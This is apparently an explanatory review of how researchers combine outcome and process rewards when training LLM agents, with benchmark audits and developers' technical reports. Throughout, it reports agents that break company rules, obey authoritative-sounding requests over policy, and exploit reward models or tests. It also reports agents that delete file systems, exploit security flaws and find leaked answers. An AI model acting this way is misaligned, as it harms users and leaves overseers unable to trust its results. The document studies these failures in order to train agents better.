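CXBench also has a submission procedure that the regulations don't require. The agent prepares a draft, the customer confirms it, and the benchmark's software submits it. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit drafts itself, the share of attempts that passed both the outcome and process checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. When they removed the checks specific to submission and rescored the same attempts, the share rose to 18.3%, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from the benchmark's own procedure.

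Even without those checks, GPT-5.4 failed another process check in 59 of the 81 attempts in which it submitted drafts itself and reached the correct result.

The judge model alone identified 329 of the 466 process failures across the benchmark. An expert who reviewed 120 attempts passed 27 of them, while the judge passed 33, so the judge may be slightly too lenient overall. However, the researchers had used those same attempts to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new ones is uncertain. The reviewers were experts in software engineering, and a failure on CXBench isn't a legal finding.

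Some rules can be tested from the final result alone. HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark from Surge AI, gives agents company handbooks that average 43 pages, along with tasks in areas such as finance and human resources. Breaking the rules can leave clear evidence in the company's records, for example when an agent dismisses an employee without authorisation or approves an expense claim it should have rejected. Programs check the final state against every criterion, without a model as judge. Lex reports in *llm agents do not reliably follow company policies* that the best result was 36.2%, by Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2. In some failures, agents followed an urgent, authoritative-sounding request instead of the handbook.

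### From audits to rewards

These audits, like the cheating rates of finished models, can't isolate the effect of a training reward. They don't show that outcome rewards caused the violations or that adherence rewards would have prevented them.

The audits show what an outcome check would reinforce if a developer used it as a reward. If Mistral were trained on the airline tasks with the τ-bench score as the reward, about three quarters of its successes at the start of training would contain a violation.

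Rewarding only clean successes would remove that problem but give the model fewer successes to learn from. If every airline task were equally hard for Mistral, about 98% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one ordinary success, but only about half would contain a clean one. The judge's accuracy might also fall during training. Cao and colleagues measured it on models that had not been trained to satisfy that judge, and Choudhury's agent learned to exploit its reward model.

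For some binding checks, a developer can make the outcome reward more informative by changing the training tasks. When every simulated customer tells the truth, an agent that never verifies a booking date earns full reward. If one customer in ten lied about the date, that agent would make forbidden cancellations, which the final database would record. The outcome reward would then favour verification, whichever lookup the agent used. This wouldn't work for the notice about written confirmation or the privacy rule, since the final database records neither.

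## Developers' reports on combining the two rewards

One way to combine the two rewards is to give no reward when an agent succeeds but breaks a rule. Developers' technical reports describe other ways. In some, the reward depends on the kind of task, while in others, expected steps count toward the reward only when an attempt has failed, or only early in training.

### Exact matching where the sequence is known

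In *Klear-AgentForge*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter agent from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on tool use, programming contests and software repair. When the agent attempts a whole task, it earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task and its output has the right format, and 0 otherwise.

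Very few attempts earned that reward, so the researchers added a second procedure for tasks with one known correct sequence of tool calls. As in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, the agent sees the earlier correct calls and earns a reward of 1 only if its next call exactly matches the recorded one. For the refund agent, this would suit the refund call, which has only one correct order and amount, but not the eligibility check, where S is as good as C.

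The researchers trained a separate version for each kind of work and then merged the versions' parameters:

| Version | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 54.8% | 32.0% | 38.2% |
| After reinforcement learning and merging | 56.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% |

The largest gain, on the airline tasks, equals about five tasks out of 50. Wang and colleagues did not train a version with only one of the two rewards, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from exact matching. In software repair, the training reward jumped after about 40 steps, just as performance on validation tasks began to fall. The agent may have memorised the training tasks or learned to exploit their tests.

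### Ranking failed attempts

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) introduces Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its developers trained a version specialised in tool calling with two scores. The outcome score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The process score is the share of items on a checklist that the attempt meets, according to a language model. It counts only for failures:

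advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage (failures only)

The outcome advantage compares an attempt with its whole group, and the process advantage compares a failure with the group's other failures. The developers reason that a successful attempt has already met every item, so extra points would count the same achievement twice. Failures differ in how close they came to success, so the agent can still learn from a group of eight failures. Because all successes get the same advantage, an attempt that succeeds by a new route is not penalized.

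An agent can succeed without meeting every requirement, though, as the airline audit by Cao and colleagues showed. If the checklist included the privacy rule, trajectory 2 would break it and still succeed, and this method would ignore the breach.

A failed attempt can also get a positive advantage. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds, one failure meets four of five checklist items, and the other six failures meet one each. With GRPO's usual normalisation, the success gets +2.47. The near miss gets −0.35 for its result and 0.5 × 2.27 for its checklist score, which totals +0.78. Training then makes the near miss more likely, including whatever made it fail. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* has a rule that would prevent this by not allowing any wrong answer a positive advantage.

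The developers used only 64 hard tasks, many of them near misses, and reused them repeatedly. They report that the average score on *τ²-Bench* rose from 32.5 to 82.5, a gain that includes the effect of further fine-tuning. The 32.5 is their own measurement of the starting model, whose official score is 81.2. The gain over the official score is only 1.3 points, but the two starting scores may not be comparable because the developers replaced the model that plays the customer. With either starting score, the figures are weak evidence about the effect of the ranking rule.

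The same developers added the two kinds of reward together to train a version specialised in web search. The agent earns points for a correct answer in the right format. It loses points for each round of searching beyond a set number and for repeating a recent search or rereading a page. These penalties discourage wasted steps without prescribing which steps to take. The report gives this version's score on GAIA, a set of questions for assistants with tools, as 95.1 in a table and 85.4 in the text. A version trained only by imitation on all the developers' tasks scored 95.2, so even the higher figure is weak evidence that the penalties help.

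### A bonus that fades

Deng and colleagues rewarded steps in one phase and answers in the next. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, shifted gradually from the first reward to the second. Their work at the Chinese company Tencent began with difficulty training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Its first programs often failed because of missing imports or undefined variables, and under an outcome reward it soon stopped using code and reasoned in text instead. A constant bonus for tool calls taught it to use code, but it then made so many calls that it ran out of room before submitting an answer.

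Their remedy is this reward:

reward = outcome + μ × min(1, 0.1 × number of valid tool calls) + format

The outcome reward is 1 or −1, and correct formatting earns 0.1. The bonus for calls has a weight μ that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over the first 200 training steps. The bonus reaches its maximum at ten calls, so even at the start of training, a failure with ten calls earns less than a success with none. Any valid call earns the bonus, whether or not it resembles an expected one.

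The second part of the method, self-imitation, stores attempts that did better than their group's average and trains the agent on them again. It reuses an attempt only if the attempt's reward still exceeds the median of recent group averages. The weight on self-imitation rises from 0 to 1 over the same 200 steps. Qin and colleagues raise it gradually because an agent that imitates its first few successes too early stops exploring. At step 50, the tool-call bonus has a weight of about 0.85 and self-imitation about 0.15. At step 150, these weights are reversed.

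They tested each part on the household game ALFWorld and the shopping task WebShop, with two underlying algorithms. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, neither part | Self-imitation | Both parts | WebShop, neither part | Self-imitation | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
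| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 75.2 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

Self-imitation helped in all eight comparisons. Adding the fading bonus then raised six scores and lowered two, by 5.4 and 3.7 points. In all eight mathematics comparisons, where the models had to learn to use code, the bonus raised scores by 0.5 to 5 points. The evidence for a fading bonus is therefore strongest where the agent would otherwise abandon a useful tool.

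Agents may keep a habit they learned from a bonus after the bonus is removed. Search agents trained with this method made about 14 calls per question, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the bonus early in training. The 7B agent beat Search-R1, which learns from final answers, on all four sets of questions that need several searches, but did worse on two of the three simpler sets.

### Hard constraints

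Under a hard constraint, a forbidden event cancels the reward, and the agent is free to do anything else:

reward = outcome × (1 if nothing forbidden happened, otherwise 0)

This is also called gating. For the refund agent, the forbidden event could be looking up an order before the identity check has succeeded. Just calling the check should not be enough. Nobody has to list the acceptable tools for the rest of the job. Lu and colleagues used this kind of constraint when they gave zero reward to any attempt in which the agent acted before it had the information it needed.

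*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a recent model, describes agents that deleted essential programs or even the whole file system during training. If such damage crashes the environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as failed, whatever else the agent achieved.

DeepSeek also tries to make some actions impossible. It restricted agents' access to the system and the network because they had exploited newly disclosed security flaws and found leaked answers on servers that distribute software packages. A refund system could likewise refuse to open an order until V had succeeded. An agent that tried to open the order too early would get an error message, verify the customer and continue, and could still earn the reward. However, it might come to rely on the block and break the rule in a system that lacks one.

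Cancelling the reward is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because a violation then earns the same as an ordinary failure. Suppose one policy breaks the rule in 10% of attempts and succeeds cleanly in 80%, while another never breaks it but succeeds in only 75%. The first earns 0.80 on average and the second 0.75, so training favours the policy that breaks the rule. To reverse this, a developer has to give violations a negative reward.

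Gating, like rewarding only clean airline runs, leaves the agent with fewer successes to learn from. Training the agent by imitation first can make it follow the right order often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

### Adding, gating and ranking for the refund agent

To compare the three combinations, take the earlier trajectories and two more. In trajectory 4, the agent follows the template and refunds the right amount. In trajectory 5, it verifies the customer, looks up the order and stops. The match is alignment fitness, which is 1 for trajectories 1 and 4, 0.8 for trajectories 2 and 3, and 0.57 for trajectory 5. Adding gives half a point for a perfect match, gating cancels the reward for an early lookup, and ranking applies the match only to failures, with a weight of 0.5. The table shows advantages, calculated by subtracting averages without dividing by the standard deviation:

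| Trajectory | Outcome only | Adding | Gating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: V, L, C, R, N, wrong amount | −0.60 | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| 2: L, V, C, R, N, correct | +0.40 | +0.38 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 3: V, L, S, R, N, correct | +0.40 | +0.38 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| 4: V, L, C, R, N, correct | +0.40 | +0.48 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| 5: V, L, then stops | −0.60 | −0.73 | −0.40 | −0.71 |

Gating is the only way of combining the two rewards that discourages the privacy violation in trajectory 2, and adding is the only one that favours C over S. If the weight on matching the expected steps faded to zero, C's advantage would fade too, but by then the agent might have stopped trying S. Ranking doesn't need a schedule for reducing this weight, because the match stops mattering once every attempt succeeds.

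Adding and ranking both favour a wrong refund over no refund, as partial credit for tool calls does. Including the right amount in the checklist would narrow the gap but not close it, because trajectory 1 would still complete more items than trajectory 5.

Gating and ranking can work together, but a trajectory that breaks a rule can still get a higher advantage than one that doesn't. If trajectory 2 counts as a failure because of its early lookup but keeps its match of 0.8, its advantage is −0.40, while trajectory 5, which broke no rule, gets −0.51. Setting the match to zero after a violation corrects this, giving −0.66 to trajectory 2 and −0.38 to trajectory 5.

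### DeepSeek's rewards since R1

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons: general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into small steps, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a trained model to judge steps risks reward hacking and adds the work of retraining it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation during reinforcement learning.

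These objections apply mainly to trained judges of reasoning. Tool calls are already separate steps, and a program can compare a call with a known correct one, as Wang and colleagues did, so no judge is needed.

R1's training still rewarded some features of the process. The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance in a separate test, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. A safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used rewards from trained preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

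*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a later account of DeepSeek's agent training, describes tasks that each consist of a problem, an environment and a system that verifies the result. It doesn't describe a return to process reward models. The reward included a capped penalty for long reasoning, and this penalty shrank as the user asked for more effort. DeepSeek compared attempts only with others at the same effort level. It had one set of AI agents build the coding tasks and another inspect them for ways to cheat, but it still frequently saw attempts at reward hacking.

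Some developers have returned to giving feedback on each small step, now by training a student model to imitate specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combined their abilities in one student. As in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, the student learns from its own attempts, but here training minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from all the specialists. The developers of Agents-A1 combined their specialists in a similar way. Imitation usually comes before reinforcement learning, but here it also comes afterwards. A specialist that has learned to fool its grader could pass the trick on to the student.

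### Isolating one part of a recipe

DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the gains from V4.1-Flash's final training to better tasks and environments, and says it introduced no new training algorithm. If data matters as much for other developers, comparing two finished models shows little about the effects of their rewards. Even a single company's report usually compares the finished model with the starting one, and many things change between the two.

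Developers also choose what to publish. Suppose a team tries ten reward combinations that make no difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 2.3 points above average by luck alone, which is more than the retail gain in *Klear-AgentForge*.

Published reports of failures are rarer and often lack detail. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out, DeepSeek says only that its failed attempts came early in the project, so they may not predict what would happen with a later model. Wang and colleagues describe one failure more fully. When they applied their imitation training to a model that already reasoned at length, nearly all its scores fell almost to zero. Before calling a tool, the model kept thinking until it reached its 64,000-token limit.

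*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the final result and changes how training divides the credit. A second model estimates the expected final reward before and after each turn, and the turn is credited with the change in that estimate. Its credit also includes the changes from later turns, with their weight multiplied by 0.8 for each additional turn, so a change five turns later has a weight of about 0.33. The method then adjusts the credit of individual tokens around the turn's average.

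With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, to 48.1%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO and 40.9% for PPO. Without the adjustment for individual tokens, it was 41.8%. More detailed credit therefore helped even though the training didn't reward any expected steps. Ren and colleagues trained each version in this comparison only once and tested the best saved model from each run. They repeated each test five times, which reduces chance variation in testing but not in training.
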